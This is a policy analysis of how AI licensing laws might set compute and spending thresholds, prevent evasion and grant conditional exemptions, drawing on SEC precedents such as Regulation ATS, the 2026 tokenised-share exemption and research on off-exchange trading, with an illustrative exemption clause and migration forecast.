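The one-third test is a sensible way to decide whether a company has done enough work to count as a model's maker, but it is less effective against splitting. Three unrelated companies could each add 2 × 10^25 operations in turn, for a total of two-thirds of the original compute, without any of them meeting the test. The Commission calls the figure indicative, so it could still set it aside in a case like this.

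The test also doesn't measure how dangerous a change is. Someone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. A law could partly address this by requiring a short notice from anyone who significantly changes a model above the absolute threshold, and reserving the full set of duties for those who pass the one-third mark.

The EU Act also handles distillation better than the American measures do. Its recitals, the explanatory notes that guide how courts read an EU law, include the compute used to generate synthetic data in the training total. That makes it harder for a developer to move compute-heavy work out of the official training run. The regulator would still have to decide how to treat a small developer that buys the data from another company and does not know how much compute went into it.

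### Look-back periods

A test that applies on one day gives companies a reason to plan around that day, as the exempt companies did with their second-quarter announcements. A longer period makes this harder. A developer that spends $900 million on AI every year would never meet a test of $1 billion in a single calendar year, but it would meet the FRONTIER Act's 36-month spending test in its fourteenth month. A company could stay below an annual threshold for a whole year by postponing a large bill from December to January, but under a rolling 36-month total it would gain only a few weeks.

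A long period also has a drawback. A developer that spent $1.5 billion in 2026 and then left the industry would still meet the bill's spending test throughout 2028. That seems tolerable if the developer still has its models, but wasteful if it has deleted them.

California's revenue test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, which makes it simple to apply but slow. A company whose annual revenue rose from nothing to $2 billion during 2027 would not become a large developer until January 2028. Nelson Mullins reads the law as continuing to cover a developer once one of its models has passed the compute threshold, even if the developer later uses less compute. This is reasonable because the model keeps its abilities when its developer trains less.

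Section 404's strict exit rule removed most of the reason for covered companies to shrink, but it also gave companies just below the threshold a stronger reason to stay there. To limit this effect, an AI regulator could keep models covered permanently but let companies leave after two or three years without a covered model in use.

### Anti-evasion clauses

No list of counting rules will anticipate every arrangement, so lawmakers often add a general ban on evasion. US law, for example, requires banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 and makes it a crime to break up a transaction to avoid the report. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a gambler who had paid a casino debt with a series of cheques, each bought for less than $10,000 in cash. Prosecutors had not proved he knew that splitting the money was illegal. Later that year, Congress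 removed the requirement to prove such knowledge.

An AI law could avoid most arguments about motive by applying the threshold to the finished model. If two companies each carry out part of a plan that produces a model above the threshold, the law could treat their work as one training run and both companies as the developer. The same rule could cover a company that stops at 9.9 × 10^25 operations and hands the model to a new firm, run by the same people, for further training.

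A general anti-evasion clause should not cover a developer that trains a smaller model and stops there. That developer has done what the threshold allows, and punishing it would make the threshold unclear to everyone. If too many capable models appear just below the threshold, the better response is to change the threshold or the measure it uses, as the Commerce Department did with chips. The summary of the FRONTIER Act from Trahan's office does not mention a general anti-evasion clause, although a broad definition of "substantial" modification could prevent some of the same evasion.

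### Making the step smaller

The more duties begin at a single threshold, the more a company will pay to stay below it. Suppose the duties in an AI law would cost a developer $12 million a year. If they all start at 10^26 operations, the developer has a reason to give up as much as $12 million a year to stay below that level. If they start at three thresholds, each adding $4 million a year, it will give up no more than $4 million a year to avoid crossing any one of them. Regulation ATS and the FRONTIER Act both add duties in stages, though not necessarily to keep firms from bunching just below a threshold.

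Each extra step also gives firms another threshold to stay below, and Ewens and colleagues found bunching at all three thresholds they studied. A few well-spaced steps are therefore better than many small ones.

A licence is harder to phase in than a set of reporting duties, because a developer either has permission or does not. The possibility of a refusal or a six-month delay could matter far more to the developer than the cost of the paperwork, so evidence from disclosure rules may understate how hard developers would try to avoid a licence. Lawmakers can still apply the surrounding duties at a lower threshold. If developers had to report runs, secure their weights and submit models for testing from 3 × 10^25 operations, a company that trimmed its run to 9.9 × 10^25 to avoid needing a licence would escape only the approval, and the regulator would already have its test results.

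## Deciding which exemptions to grant and on what conditions

Even a well-placed threshold will cover some developers that lawmakers would rather not license, such as a start-up with one large model or a university laboratory. Lawmakers can exempt these developers on certain conditions, as the SEC has done twice for trading venues, in 1998 and in September 2026.

### The bargain behind Regulation ATS

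By 1998 cheap computing had allowed private companies to build trading systems that competed directly with the exchanges. When it announced Regulation ATS, the SEC (1998) reasoned that treating these systems as ordinary broker-dealers caused few problems while they were small. But once a system handled a lot of trading, a computer failure there could disrupt the wider market, and nobody was adequately monitoring it for manipulation.

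Requiring every system to register as an exchange would have closed these gaps but placed a heavy burden on the companies running the systems. An exchange must enforce the securities laws against its own participants, and in 1998 it also had to seek public comment and the SEC's approval for every change to its rules. A company that often redesigned its software would have spent much of its time waiting for approval.

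The technology was also still changing. The SEC noted that its framework was more than sixty years old and was not designed for many of the services these systems offered. It therefore let most of the systems choose between registering as an exchange and registering as a broker-dealer with some extra duties.

| | Exchange | ATS under the 1998 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Before opening | Wait for the SEC's approval | Register as a broker-dealer and file a notice |
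| Changing how it works | Public comment and SEC approval, with some exceptions | Report the change |
| Policing traders | Must enforce the securities laws against its participants | No such duty; an outside self-regulatory body does it |
| Punishing traders | Can discipline its members | Can only exclude them |
| Admitting customers | Must not discriminate unfairly | Free to choose until it reaches 20% of trading in a security |
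| Showing prices | Publishes its best orders | Publishes displayed orders once it reaches 5% |
| Name | Can call itself an exchange | Cannot use "exchange" or "stock market" |

An ATS could not police its customers more widely without becoming an exchange, because the law puts private policing of that kind under the SEC's supervision. That policing passed instead to bodies such as the NASD, and the SEC promised to help them develop real-time surveillance of the exempt systems. An AI exemption also needs another body to take over the duties it lifts. If a law excuses a developer from testing whether its model can help make a biological weapon, that test will not happen unless a public body runs it.

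On the same day, the SEC also loosened its rules for exchanges. Without prior approval, they could now list certain new products and run a pilot trading system for up to two years within strict volume limits. This narrowed the gap between the two forms of regulation, so venues had less to gain by choosing the lighter one. An AI regulator could similarly approve routine model updates automatically and reserve full review for large changes.

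### The 2026 exemption for tokenised shares

The SEC's order of 17 September 2026 lets some venues trade tokenised shares without registering as exchanges or complying with Regulation ATS. Each venue runs pools of assets instead of matching orders, and a formula sets the price according to what a pool contains.

In one common design, the number of shares in the pool times the number of dollars must stay constant. A pool with 1,000 tokenised shares and $50,000 in dollar-backed tokens starts with a price of $50 a share. A customer who buys 10 shares leaves 990, so the pool must hold about $50,505, and the customer pays about $505. Buying 100 shares instead would cost about $5,556, or $55.56 each. Rules that protect the best publicly quoted order make little sense in a market without quoted orders, and Morrison Foerster gives this as one reason for the exemption.

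Mark (2026), in *SEC Issues “Innovation Exemption” to Facilitate the Trading of Tokenized NMS Stock*, reprints the SEC's summary of the conditions. A token must carry the same rights as the ordinary share. The venue must make its trading software public and open to audit, disclose its affiliates' trading, and stop trading a share whenever the main exchange does. If an unrelated firm created the token, the company whose shares it represents must get notice and a chance to object. Morrison Foerster adds that venues cannot lend customers money to buy tokenised shares and must report trades soon after they happen. The laws against fraud and manipulation still apply.

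The order also caps each venue's size. It limits the number of stocks to 75 or 250, depending on the stocks' tier, and the trading volume in each stock, which also varies by tier. A tokenised-share venue that reaches its limit in a stock has to pause trading in it, so the experiment stays small even if it proves popular. An ATS that grows past 5% takes on more duties but can keep trading.

No official has to approve a venue. According to *Plan B Is Already Operational* (2026), by the pseudonymous newsletter writer crypto research regulation lab, an operator publishes a notice on its own website at least 30 days before opening and tells the SEC within one business day. It must also give 20 days' notice of important changes and warn customers that the SEC will not review complaints about unfair refusals of access. EconoTimes' *SEC Exemption Sets Public-Chain Rule for Tokenized-Stock AMM Venues*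 (2026) points out that being on the SEC's list of notices does not establish that a venue qualifies. An operator that misread the conditions could therefore open a venue and keep it running until somebody noticed the mistake.

Licensed exchanges have a slower route. According to the SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2026), Nasdaq asked on 8 September 2025 to trade tokenised shares and received permission on 18 March 2026. Nasdaq's request was novel, so later ones may take less time. But a six-month wait, compared with 30 days for the exemption, gives firms a strong reason to prefer the exemption.

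The first venue to file a notice was OKXICE, a joint venture between the cryptocurrency company OKX and ICE, the parent of the New York Stock Exchange. It opened on 23 November with six stocks and plans for 113, according to Basis Desk's *OKX and ICE Launch OKXICE Tokenized Stock Venue* (2026), an AI-generated news report. The same report counted 67 companies that had opted out, including Apple and Nvidia, so the right to object has already limited which stocks the venue can offer.

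TSV LLC uses a different model. Canton Strategic Holdings, a Nasdaq-listed company, arranged to tokenise its own shares there (Basis Desk, *Canton Strategic to Tokenize US Stock Under SEC Rules*, 2026). On 4 December, Basar's *First TSV Trade Provides Template* (2026) reported the first trade and presented it as a way for companies to keep control of the process.

### The SEC's reasons and its critics

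WilmerHale's *The Innovation Exemption Arrives* (2026) sets out the commissioners' reasons. Chairman Paul Atkins called the order an interim step after Congress failed to advance the CLARITY Act, a bill on digital assets. Commissioner Hester Peirce wanted to observe how people use tokenised shares and how the new venues interact with ordinary markets. She had earlier described a "chicken-and-egg" problem in which companies hesitate to issue tokenised shares because so few venues trade them, as reported in Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Considers Conditional Exemption for Tokenized Securities*.

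Commissioner Mark Uyeda noted that the SEC had used exemptions to nurture money market funds, index funds and exchange-traded funds. These are impressive successes, but a fair test of the method would also count the exemptions that led nowhere or did harm.

SIFMA objects mainly to the SEC's procedure. The SEC published a discussion paper and a proposal and received seventy comment letters before it adopted Regulation ATS, but it invited comments on the 2026 order only after issuing it. SIFMA argues that early design choices will shape how the market works long before permanent rules arrive. It also wants the SEC to require a company's consent before an outsider's token can trade, give companies more time to object, and let them opt out everywhere at once.

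A year earlier, SIFMA's *Regarding Requests for Exemptive Relief from the Federal Securities Laws* had warned that a small controlled trial has different risks from a busy market, and asked for a smooth transition from any exemption to permanent rules. The WFE, the exchanges' global trade body, urged the SEC not to exempt "firms attempting to bypass regulatory principles". Better Markets had argued in response to the SEC's 2022 proposal that the same rules should apply whatever technology a venue uses, and the exemption departs from that principle.

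Many of these critics represent firms that could lose business to the new venues, although ICE's half share in OKXICE shows that incumbents can use an exemption too. Whatever its motives, SIFMA's point about the route out of the exemption is persuasive. After five years, the venues will have customers, investors and staff who depend on the exemption, and the SEC will find it much harder to let it lapse.

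For AI, the trading cap and the expiry date are better precedents than the notice procedure. A 30-day notice would be enough for an AI experiment that the developer can switch off, but not for publishing a model's weights.

### Small developers and university research

The SEC could exempt trading systems with low volume because they have little effect on the market. The equivalent argument for AI is weaker, because a company with thirty employees might build a model as good at designing viruses as one from a company with three thousand.

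The better argument for exempting small developers is about cost and competition. A small company has fewer lawyers and testers, and is less able to survive a long delay before its first sale.

If the exemption is generous, large companies will find uses for it. One could pay an independent start-up to train a model and buy exclusive access to it, or a group of senior researchers could leave, take a large investment and work without a licence for several years. A test of common ownership would miss both arrangements. The law could count donated or discounted computing time as spending, and require a licence before anyone buys control of an exempt model or exclusive rights to it.

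The government should also reduce small developers' costs before it exempts them from safety checks. It could test their models free of charge, accept shorter applications and publish a standard security plan for them to adopt. The developers would still have to show that a model lacks the dangerous abilities the licence covers. If a small company can't afford to protect a dangerous model's weights, that is a reason for it not to have the model.

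University research has a stronger claim to an exemption, since academics check what companies say about their own models and often study questions that no company would pay for. Few universities could afford a training run above 10^26 operations, so an exemption would leave little dangerous activity unlicensed today, but it would also help few academics. Most need access to companies' models and permission to modify them, and a licensing law could protect both directly.

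A research exemption is risky because "research" describes most of what a frontier laboratory does. A company could put its largest training run in a university institute that it funds. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, partly addressed this. It exempted accredited universities when they did academic research, but anyone who later acquired full rights to a university's model took on the developer's duties.

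A research exemption should also depend on how people use the model. It could allow training and experiments on isolated computers, up to a fixed amount of compute, and end when anyone sells access, publishes the weights or uses the model outside the study. The exchanges' two-year pilots are a useful precedent because they tested a new idea under a volume limit and then required a decision about it.

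### Open-weight models

One argument for exempting open-weight models is that requiring a licence could suppress many of their benefits. With the weights, researchers can examine a model without its developer's consent, hospitals can run it without sending patients' records to another company, and start-ups can build on it without fearing a price rise. Open weights also make it harder for a few companies to control access to AI. If a licence were required, volunteers and small groups would struggle to apply, and a developer with no income from a model would have little reason to pay for a review.

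The case against an exemption is that the developer cannot withdraw or repair downloaded copies of a model, or stop users from removing its safeguards. The SEC faces a milder version of this problem with tokenised shares, which still have an issuer and an owner whom a court can reach. EconoTimes reported in November that senators had asked who was responsible for oversight once the tokens leave a venue's platform.

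A blanket exemption for open models would also change how developers behave. A developer that expected to fail a review could publish its model instead, which would make the riskiest form of release the easiest. A company might also call a model open, and so qualify for the exemption, while keeping its training data secret and forbidding competitors to use the model. The public would then get few of the benefits of openness.

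Supporters have a good reply where equally capable models are already public, since one more adds little danger. A regulator could therefore allow publication if tests show that a model is no more dangerous than those already available. It would have to compare new models with a fixed list drawn up on a known date. If each new model were instead allowed to score 10% higher on a test of dangerous skills than the best model already published, the permitted score would more than double after eight releases, even though each increase would look small.

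The sensible exemption is from duties that a developer of open-weight models cannot perform, such as monitoring users or reporting every misuse. It should not cover the check before release. For models above the threshold, the regulator could require testers to remove the safeguards and try to train the model further, as an attacker would. It could also require a few months of access through an API before publication, while the developer can still switch the model off. Some harmless models would reach the public late as a result, and that cost seems acceptable for the few that are close to the frontier. (Models published abroad raise a separate problem of jurisdiction.)

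### Government use and models already released

Governments will want an exemption for defence and intelligence work, like the one in the EU AI Act. A civilian regulator may lack the security clearances to review a military model, and an adversary could learn what a country is building from a public register of training runs. Contractors are the most likely to move work into such an exemption. A company could train a model under a defence contract, keep the weights and then use them in its own research or products.

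To prevent this, the exemption should cover only the government's use, not the model or the company. The contractor would need a licence before using the same weights for anything else. Inside government, a reviewer with security clearance from outside the agency that ordered the model could run the tests a civilian model would face. Secrecy is a reason to restrict who sees the results, but not to skip the tests, because it does not make a model less likely to malfunction.

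Applying a new licensing law to models already on the market raises a problem of fairness, because their developers broke no rule by releasing them, and hospitals, schools and businesses may depend on these models. The EU AI Act gave developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 two more years to comply.

Exempting old models permanently would encourage developers to rush out new ones before the law took effect, then keep improving them under the same names. Lawmakers could prevent the rush by setting the cut-off at the date a bill is introduced. The exemption should cover a model only as it stood on that date, apart from security repairs. A developer that added 1% to the training compute, or connected the model to powerful new tools, would have to apply for a licence. Other old models still in service could have two years to go through testing.

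### Whether licensing protects incumbents

Critics of licensing argue that large companies welcome it because it keeps out competitors. The simplest reason is its fixed costs. If a licence costs $12 million a year, it adds 0.4% to the annual expenses of a developer that spends $3 billion and 20% to those of one that spends $60 million. Large companies also know the officials, supply the experts who help write the tests, and can sell existing products while they wait for a decision.

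The securities record supports this concern, since the Delta system's established competitors sued the SEC for treating the system leniently. Regulation ATS made it harder for incumbents to use exchange registration this way, because it gave new venues a lawful alternative.

Defenders of licensing reply that the licence seldom keeps newcomers out, because a frontier developer must already pay for a very large training run. This is true of companies with billions to spend, but the argument is less convincing for those just behind the leaders, and it will weaken further if better methods let small teams build frontier models cheaply. Those teams would also pose more risk than they do now, so a wider exemption would not obviously be the right response. Free testing, fees that rise with revenue and firm deadlines for decisions would reduce smaller developers' disadvantage without dropping the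 safety check.

Political favouritism is harder to deal with. The Center for American Progress raised this danger about the administration's interventions in June 2026. A licensing law can require the agency to publish its criteria, give written reasons and allow appeals. Courts can hold an agency to such rules, as Easterbrook did in the Delta case.

These safeguards have limits. Judges often defer to an agency on technical safety questions, and a developer that has already lost the market because of a delay may prefer to please the regulator rather than sue. With perhaps a dozen applicants, officials will also know whom each decision helps.

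Officials have room for favouritism if they grant exemptions one at a time. Regulation ATS replaced most of the SEC staff's individual no-action letters with published conditions under which any company could qualify. An AI law should likewise write its exemptions for classes of developer. It could still allow an individual waiver in an emergency, provided the regulator publishes its reasons and the waiver ends within a few months.

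### A worked exemption for small developers

The clause below applies these points to a small company that wants to train a model just above a licensing threshold of 10^26 operations. Its figures are illustrative.

1. Purpose. This exemption allows small developers to train frontier models and sell access to them without a licence, so that they can compete with larger companies.
2. Size limit. A developer qualifies if it and its affiliates have spent less than $200 million on AI development in the past 36 months. This total includes the expected cost of the planned training run and the market value of any free or discounted computing time. The exemption covers models trained with no more than 3 × 10^26 operations.
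3. Duties. The developer must notify the regulator 30 days before training begins, protect the weights as a licence holder would, and submit the finished model for testing. Until the tests end, it may run the model only on isolated computers. It must report serious incidents within 72 hours.
4. Testing. The regulator has 45 days to test the model for a published list of dangerous abilities. If it finds none, or misses the deadline, the developer may use the model and sell access to it.
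5. Exclusions. The developer may not publish the weights, transfer them or sell exclusive rights to the model without a licence.
6. Loss of the exemption. If the regulator finds a listed ability at any time, or the developer breaches a duty, the developer must suspend the model and apply for a licence.
7. Expiry. The exemption ends three years after it takes effect. The regulator must publish a review of it by the end of the second year, and may replace it only after public comment. A developer that applies for a licence at least six months before the end may keep its tested models in service until the regulator decides.

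Suppose a start-up has spent $120 million in three years and expects its next run, of 2 × 10^26 operations, to cost $50 million. Its total of $170 million is below the limit. If it gives notice on 1 February, it can begin training on 3 March. If it then submits the finished model on 1 June, the regulator has until 16 July to finish testing. If a cloud company had also given the start-up $40 million of free computing time, its total would have been $210 million and it would have needed a licence.

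The three-year term is shorter than the SEC's five because AI methods change faster than share trading, and a size limit that makes sense now may soon admit much more capable models. The 45-day deadline is the riskiest part of the clause because an overloaded regulator could let a dangerous model through by doing nothing. The ban on publishing weights makes that risk easier to accept, because the regulator can still order the developer to switch the model off. If the regulator regularly missed its deadlines, lawmakers would have to give it more testers or narrow the exemption.

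## Estimating how much activity an exemption will draw and what harm follows

Before granting an exemption, lawmakers should estimate how many developers will use it and how much risk will move with them. US share trading is the best-documented case to learn from, because trade reports are public and economists have long studied why so much trading moved off the exchanges.

### Two decades of off-exchange trading

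No single source covers the whole period, so the table combines several. The oldest figures come from the SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) and cover trades by broker-dealers and by ATSs that did not display their orders. Two later figures come from SIFMA. The rest come from the exchange operator Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* (2026) and *Market Metrics That Matter* (2026), the wholesaler Virtu's *US Market Structure Monthly* (2026), and the August issue of the broker Rosenblatt's *US Securities Volumes* (2026). Earlier figures would mean little, because until 2006 every trade on Nasdaq was legally off-exchange.

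| Period | Off-exchange share of US share volume | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2005 | 29.4% for Nasdaq-listed shares, 13.0% for NYSE-listed | SEC |
| February 2014 | 38.6% for Nasdaq-listed, 34.6% for NYSE-listed | SEC |
| 2016 | 35.2% | SIFMA |
| 2024 | 47.0% | Cboe |
| 2025 | 50.6% | Cboe |
| February 2026 | 47.8% | SIFMA |
| March 2026 | 46.5% | Virtu |
| April 2026 | 48.9% | Virtu |
| June 2026 | 48.8% | Cboe |
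| July 2026 | 50.1% | Cboe |
| August 2026 | About 50.5% | Cboe and Rosenblatt |

In 2025, off-exchange trading exceeded half of all volume for a full year for the first time. Its share then fell, and in March 2026 it was the lowest since June 2024, according to Virtu (2026).

These figures count shares, so cheap shares weigh heavily. A trade of 1,000 shares at 50 cents counts a thousand times as much as a trade of one $500 share, although both are worth $500. Measured by value, off-exchange trading made up 42.7% of the market in February 2026, about five points less than by share count. But cheap shares do not explain the whole trend. The July issue of Rosenblatt's *US Securities Volumes* (2026) shows that shares priced below a dollar fell that month to their smallest part of the market since May 2022. Off-exchange trading still made up a larger part of the market than before.

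### Dark pools, dealers and retail orders

Dark pools handled 17.7% of US share volume in 2025, according to Rosenblatt's *Let There Be Light*, which counts single-dealer platforms as dark pools. Other off-exchange trades made up 32.9% of volume. These were retail orders that wholesalers filled, trades that brokers arranged by hand or took onto their own books, and trades at the closing price. Wholesalers' retail business was therefore at most 32.9% of volume, and probably well below that, since SIFMA cites an estimate that retail investors accounted for 21% of all trading that year.

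In Cboe's breakdown of the same trades by legal form, alternative trading systems (ATSs) handled 18.7% of off-exchange volume. Dealers, whom the 1934 definition of an exchange left out, handled the rest. The conditional exemption the SEC created for ATSs in 1998 therefore covers about 9.5% of all US share trading. Anyone who had forecast only the activity under the new exemption in 1998 would have missed about four-fifths of today's off-exchange volume.

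Large block trades by pension funds and other institutions, the best-known justification for the exemption, account for little of the recent growth. Block-focused pools were among the worst performers of 2025, and Rosenblatt reports that the market share of block trades on ATSs fell to a new low.

Hidden trading also grew on the exchanges themselves. According to the SEC, hidden orders at the median exchange accounted for 16% of the volume in company shares in early 2015 and 30.7% in the spring of 2025. Many traders were therefore able to conceal their orders without leaving a licensed venue.

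### Why the trading moved

Listed options offer a rough test of how much the legal exemptions mattered. Retail investors trade options heavily and wholesalers pay brokers for options orders, yet the SEC notes that listed options have no off-exchange market. This suggests that trading could leave the exchanges only because exchange regulation had gaps, and that other forces, such as retail demand and payments to brokers, determined how much left. The comparison is imperfect because options markets rely more on dealers' quotes and have far more separate products.

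The market rules the SEC adopted in 2005 may be one cause of hidden trading. They include a ban on trading at worse than the best public price, so an institution's broker may have to trade against small orders on several exchanges before it can reach a larger one, which alerts other traders. Nasdaq argues that the ban also left exchanges competing mainly on speed and fees, and so indirectly encouraged hidden trading. The number of exchanges trading listed shares has grown from eight, plus Nasdaq, to 17.

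The timing fits only part of this account. The off-exchange share of trading in NYSE-listed stocks rose by more than 21 percentage points between 2005 and 2014, as electronic trading replaced the exchange's floor. The overall off-exchange share then climbed by another 15 points while the 2005 rules stayed largely the same. The SEC expects that repealing the ban could send somewhat more trading off-exchange. Citadel Securities, one of the largest wholesalers, opposes repeal and says it could hurt public exchanges, according to Finance Magnates' *The SEC Wants to Scrap a 20-Year Stock Rule*. If the SEC and Citadel are right, the ban has been keeping some trading on exchanges.

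Minimum price steps give dealers a clearer advantage. If the best public prices for a share are $10.00 and $10.01, a wholesaler can sell to a retail buyer at $10.008, but an exchange ordinarily cannot display that offer because it must quote in whole cents. Kwan, Masulis and McInish (2015), in *Trading Rules, Competition for Order Flow and Market Fragmentation*, compared shares just below $1, where the minimum step is a hundredth of a cent, with shares just above $1, where it is a full cent. Dark venues won more of the trading where the larger step applied.

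But finer price steps alone do not bring the orders back. Cboe runs a programme on one of its exchanges that offers retail orders price improvements of a tenth of a cent. In 2025 the programme handled 2.8 million shares a day, in a market that traded 17.6 billion.

Fees and payments help to explain why. Exchanges may charge a broker up to 30 cents per 100 shares for trading against a displayed order. (The SEC voted in 2024 to cut this to 10 cents but had not put the cut into effect by June 2026.) A wholesaler usually charges a retail broker nothing and often pays for the order, a practice called payment for order flow. The difference in price for the customer is smaller. In September 2025 wholesalers beat the best public price by an average of 0.55 cents a share, against about 0.49 cents for a comparable measure of exchange trades, according to Global Trading's *SIG takes execution-quality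 lead as October price improvement jumps*. On 100 shares, the customer gains about 6 cents from the wholesaler's better price, while the broker avoids up to 30 cents in exchange fees.

Wholesalers can afford this because retail customers seldom know something about a company that the dealer doesn't. A dealer who buys from a well-informed seller tends to lose money when the price falls soon afterwards. Retail orders carry less of that risk, so they would attract dealers even if the law banned payment for order flow.

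The number of such orders has also grown. Retail investors made up about 10% of trading historically, roughly half of their 2025 share. Suppose 80% of retail trading took place off-exchange in both 2016 and 2025, and that the 10% figure applies to 2016. Retail orders would then account for 8 points of the 35.2% in 2016. The other 27.2 points would come from other investors, who would be doing about 30% of their trading off-exchange. If everyone had kept the same habits, the growth of retail trading would have lifted the total to:

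(21% × 80%) + (79% × 30.2%) = 40.7%

That is 5.5 points of a 15.4-point rise. If every retail trade took place off-exchange, the figure would be 7.9 points. On these assumptions, retail growth explains between a third and a half of the increase, and the rest came from investors who changed where they traded. Single-dealer platforms, which mainly serve institutions, probably account for part of that shift.

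### Which orders leave the exchange

The harm from migration depends on who leaves. *Do Dark Pools Harm Price Discovery?* (Zhu, 2014) models a market in which some traders know what a share is worth and others trade for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. Both groups can use an exchange, where a trade is certain but costs the spread between the buying and selling prices, or a dark pool, which charges no spread but may not find a match.

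Suppose a share trades at about $50 and good news, known only to informed traders, makes it worth $51. In the dark pool, uninformed traders want to buy 100 shares and sell 100, and informed traders want to buy another 50. Buyers want 150 shares and sellers offer 100, so each buyer has a two-thirds chance of trading, while every seller is certain to trade. An uninformed trader, who is equally likely to be buying or selling, has an average chance of trading of about 83%. Informed traders are always on the side with more orders, so the pool suits them less well.

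Informed traders therefore tend to choose the exchange, while uninformed traders tend to use the dark pool. Under the conditions Zhu considered most natural, this sorting makes exchange prices more informative, because fewer random orders obscure the informed ones. It also makes trading on the exchange more expensive, because market makers widen their spreads to cover losses to better-informed customers. When the news is important enough, the wider spread drives some informed traders into the dark pool too.

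The result depends on letting both informed and uninformed traders choose their venue. *A Glimpse into the Dark* (Ye 2011) fixed where the uninformed traders went and let the informed trader divide orders between the exchange and the dark pool. In that model, the informed trader traded less aggressively on the exchange to protect the price in the pool, which made price discovery worse.

*Shades of Darkness* (Menkveld, Yueshen and Zhu, 2017) proposes that traders follow a "pecking order" of venues. They first try dark pools that match orders at the midpoint, which are cheap but may not fill the order, then other dark pools, and finally exchanges, which cost more but fill orders at once. In data on 117 US shares from October 2010, trading moved down this order towards the exchanges after surprise company earnings, economic news and jumps in expected volatility, when waiting is riskier and traders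 will pay for certainty.

The dip in spring 2026 fits this pattern. In March the typical spread on a large US stock widened from 0.069% to 0.077% of its price, and the off-exchange share of trading fell. In April the spread narrowed to 0.064% and the off-exchange share recovered, though no exemption had changed. Volatility does not explain the longer trend, however, because the 2025 review in Rosenblatt's *US Securities Volumes* shows that average expected volatility rose by a fifth in the year that off-exchange trading reached its record.

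### The level at which dark trading does harm

Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2015), in *Dark Trading and Price Discovery*, looked for the level of hidden trading above which public prices become less accurate. They studied Australian shares between 2008 and 2011 and separated large block trades from smaller dark trades. Their measures of accuracy included how well past price changes predicted the next ones, since changes should be hard to predict if prices already reflect what traders know.

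Comparing shares with more and less dark trading could mislead, because traders may choose to trade dark in shares whose prices are already inefficient. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš therefore also used variation from outside the share, including changes in market rules and the amount of dark trading in similar shares. They found that low levels of dark trading were harmless or even helpful. Above roughly 10% of the value traded in a share, dark trades below block size made prices less efficient, but they found no such harm from block trades.

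Other studies disagree about whether dark trading helps or harms markets. *Diving into Dark Pools* (Buti, Rindi and Werner, 2011) used data from 11 US pools and found that more dark pool trading was associated with narrower spreads and lower short-term volatility, though its link to price efficiency was more mixed. *The Impact of Dark Trading and Visible Fragmentation on Market Quality* (Degryse, de Jong and van Kervel, 2015) found that dark trading was associated with worse trading conditions in 52 Dutch shares. *Should We Be Afraid of the Dark?* (Foley and Putniņš, 2016) studied Canadian and Australian limits on dark trading and concluded that one type of dark trading had been beneficial.

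The Australian figure covers dark trades below block size, measured by value, whereas the 50.6% for the United States in 2025 counts shares and includes blocks, retail orders and trades at the closing price. The Australian figure therefore does not mean that the United States passed a danger point long ago. The shape of the curve is more useful to other regulators. If the first tenth of activity to leave does no harm and the next tenth does, a forecast that assumes the same harm from every departure will be wrong about both.

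### A method for AI

No study has measured migration under an AI licence, so the approach below is inferred from the trading record. A forecaster would start by listing every lawful substitute for licensed activity, including those that no exemption mentions. The next step would be to assess what each substitute saves the developer, what the developer gives up by using it and how much of the danger remains.

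| Substitute | Cost saved | What the developer loses | Risk that moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train just below the threshold | The whole licence process | Some capability, and customers who want the best model | Nearly all, if the smaller model is almost as capable |
| Keep the model in-house, where only release needs a licence | Review and delay | All income from selling access | Theft, staff misuse and faults in the model; little public misuse |
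| Publish the weights under an open-model exemption | Review, and the cost of serving users | Control of the model and most direct income | All of it, permanently |
| Train in another country | The home licence | Local staff, chips and perhaps access to the home market | Most of it, with less oversight |
| Adapt another company's model | The cost of training as well as the licence | Independence from the supplier | Depends on the changes |

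A developer will consider leaving when the licence costs more than the substitute:

cost of the licence = fees and testing + profit lost while waiting + (chance of refusal × profit lost if refused)

cost of the substitute = profit lost by moving

The market share record suggests adjusting the estimate for urgency. Exchanges regain business in turbulent markets because they offer the fastest and surest trade. Getting an AI licence, by contrast, would take longer than using a substitute, so a close race would push more developers towards the substitutes.

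Dealers draw the safer retail orders away from exchanges, which leaves the exchanges with the riskier ones. An exemption from AI licensing would probably draw away the riskier models instead, because a developer that expects its model to fail the review gains the most from avoiding it. A forecaster who assumed that exempt models were as safe on average as licensed ones would then underestimate the harm.

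### A worked forecast

The figures in this example are invented to show the method. Suppose a law requires a licence to release any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and developers plan ten such models for the coming year. Fees and testing cost $12 million per model, and the three-month review costs the developer a quarter of the model's first-year sales profit. For now, we assume that the regulator approves every application.

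| | 3 leading companies | 5 followers | 2 research laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year value of each model | $2 billion, all from sales | $100 million, all from sales | $200 million, of which $10 million from sales |
| Cost of a licence | $512 million | $37 million | $14.5 million |
| Cost of training a smaller model | $1.2 billion | $20 million | $40 million |
| Cost of keeping the model in-house | $2 billion | $100 million | $10 million |
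| Cheapest choice | Get a licence | Train a smaller model | Keep it in-house |

Seven of the ten models are not covered by the licence, but they represent only 13% of the total value. A regulator would therefore think the law was working well if it measured coverage by value, but that it had failed if it counted models.

Neither figure measures the danger, so the forecaster has to estimate it separately. If each leader's and each laboratory's model carries 10 points of risk and each follower's carries 6, the total is 80. If a licence halves a model's risk and everyone obtains one, the total falls to 40. With migration, if a smaller model keeps 90% of its original risk and an in-house model keeps 60%, the leaders contribute 15 points, the followers 27 and the laboratories 12, for a total of 54. The law still removes 26 points, about two-thirds of the 40 its drafters would have expected if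 they had ignored the substitutes.

In the forecast, the length of the review drives developers away from the licence. If the review took two weeks, a licence would cost each follower about $16 million, less than training a smaller model. All five would apply, and the total risk would fall to 42. But a hurried review may catch less. If it cut each licensed model's risk by only 30%, the total would be 54, the same as with the slow review. A faster review is therefore worth having only if it keeps most of the slow review's effect on risk.

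The followers' choice depends heavily on the guess that training a smaller model costs them 20% of their profit. If it cost them more than 37%, they would all prefer a licence. Real companies have different costs and would not all switch at the same point, so a forecaster should try a range of values for each company.

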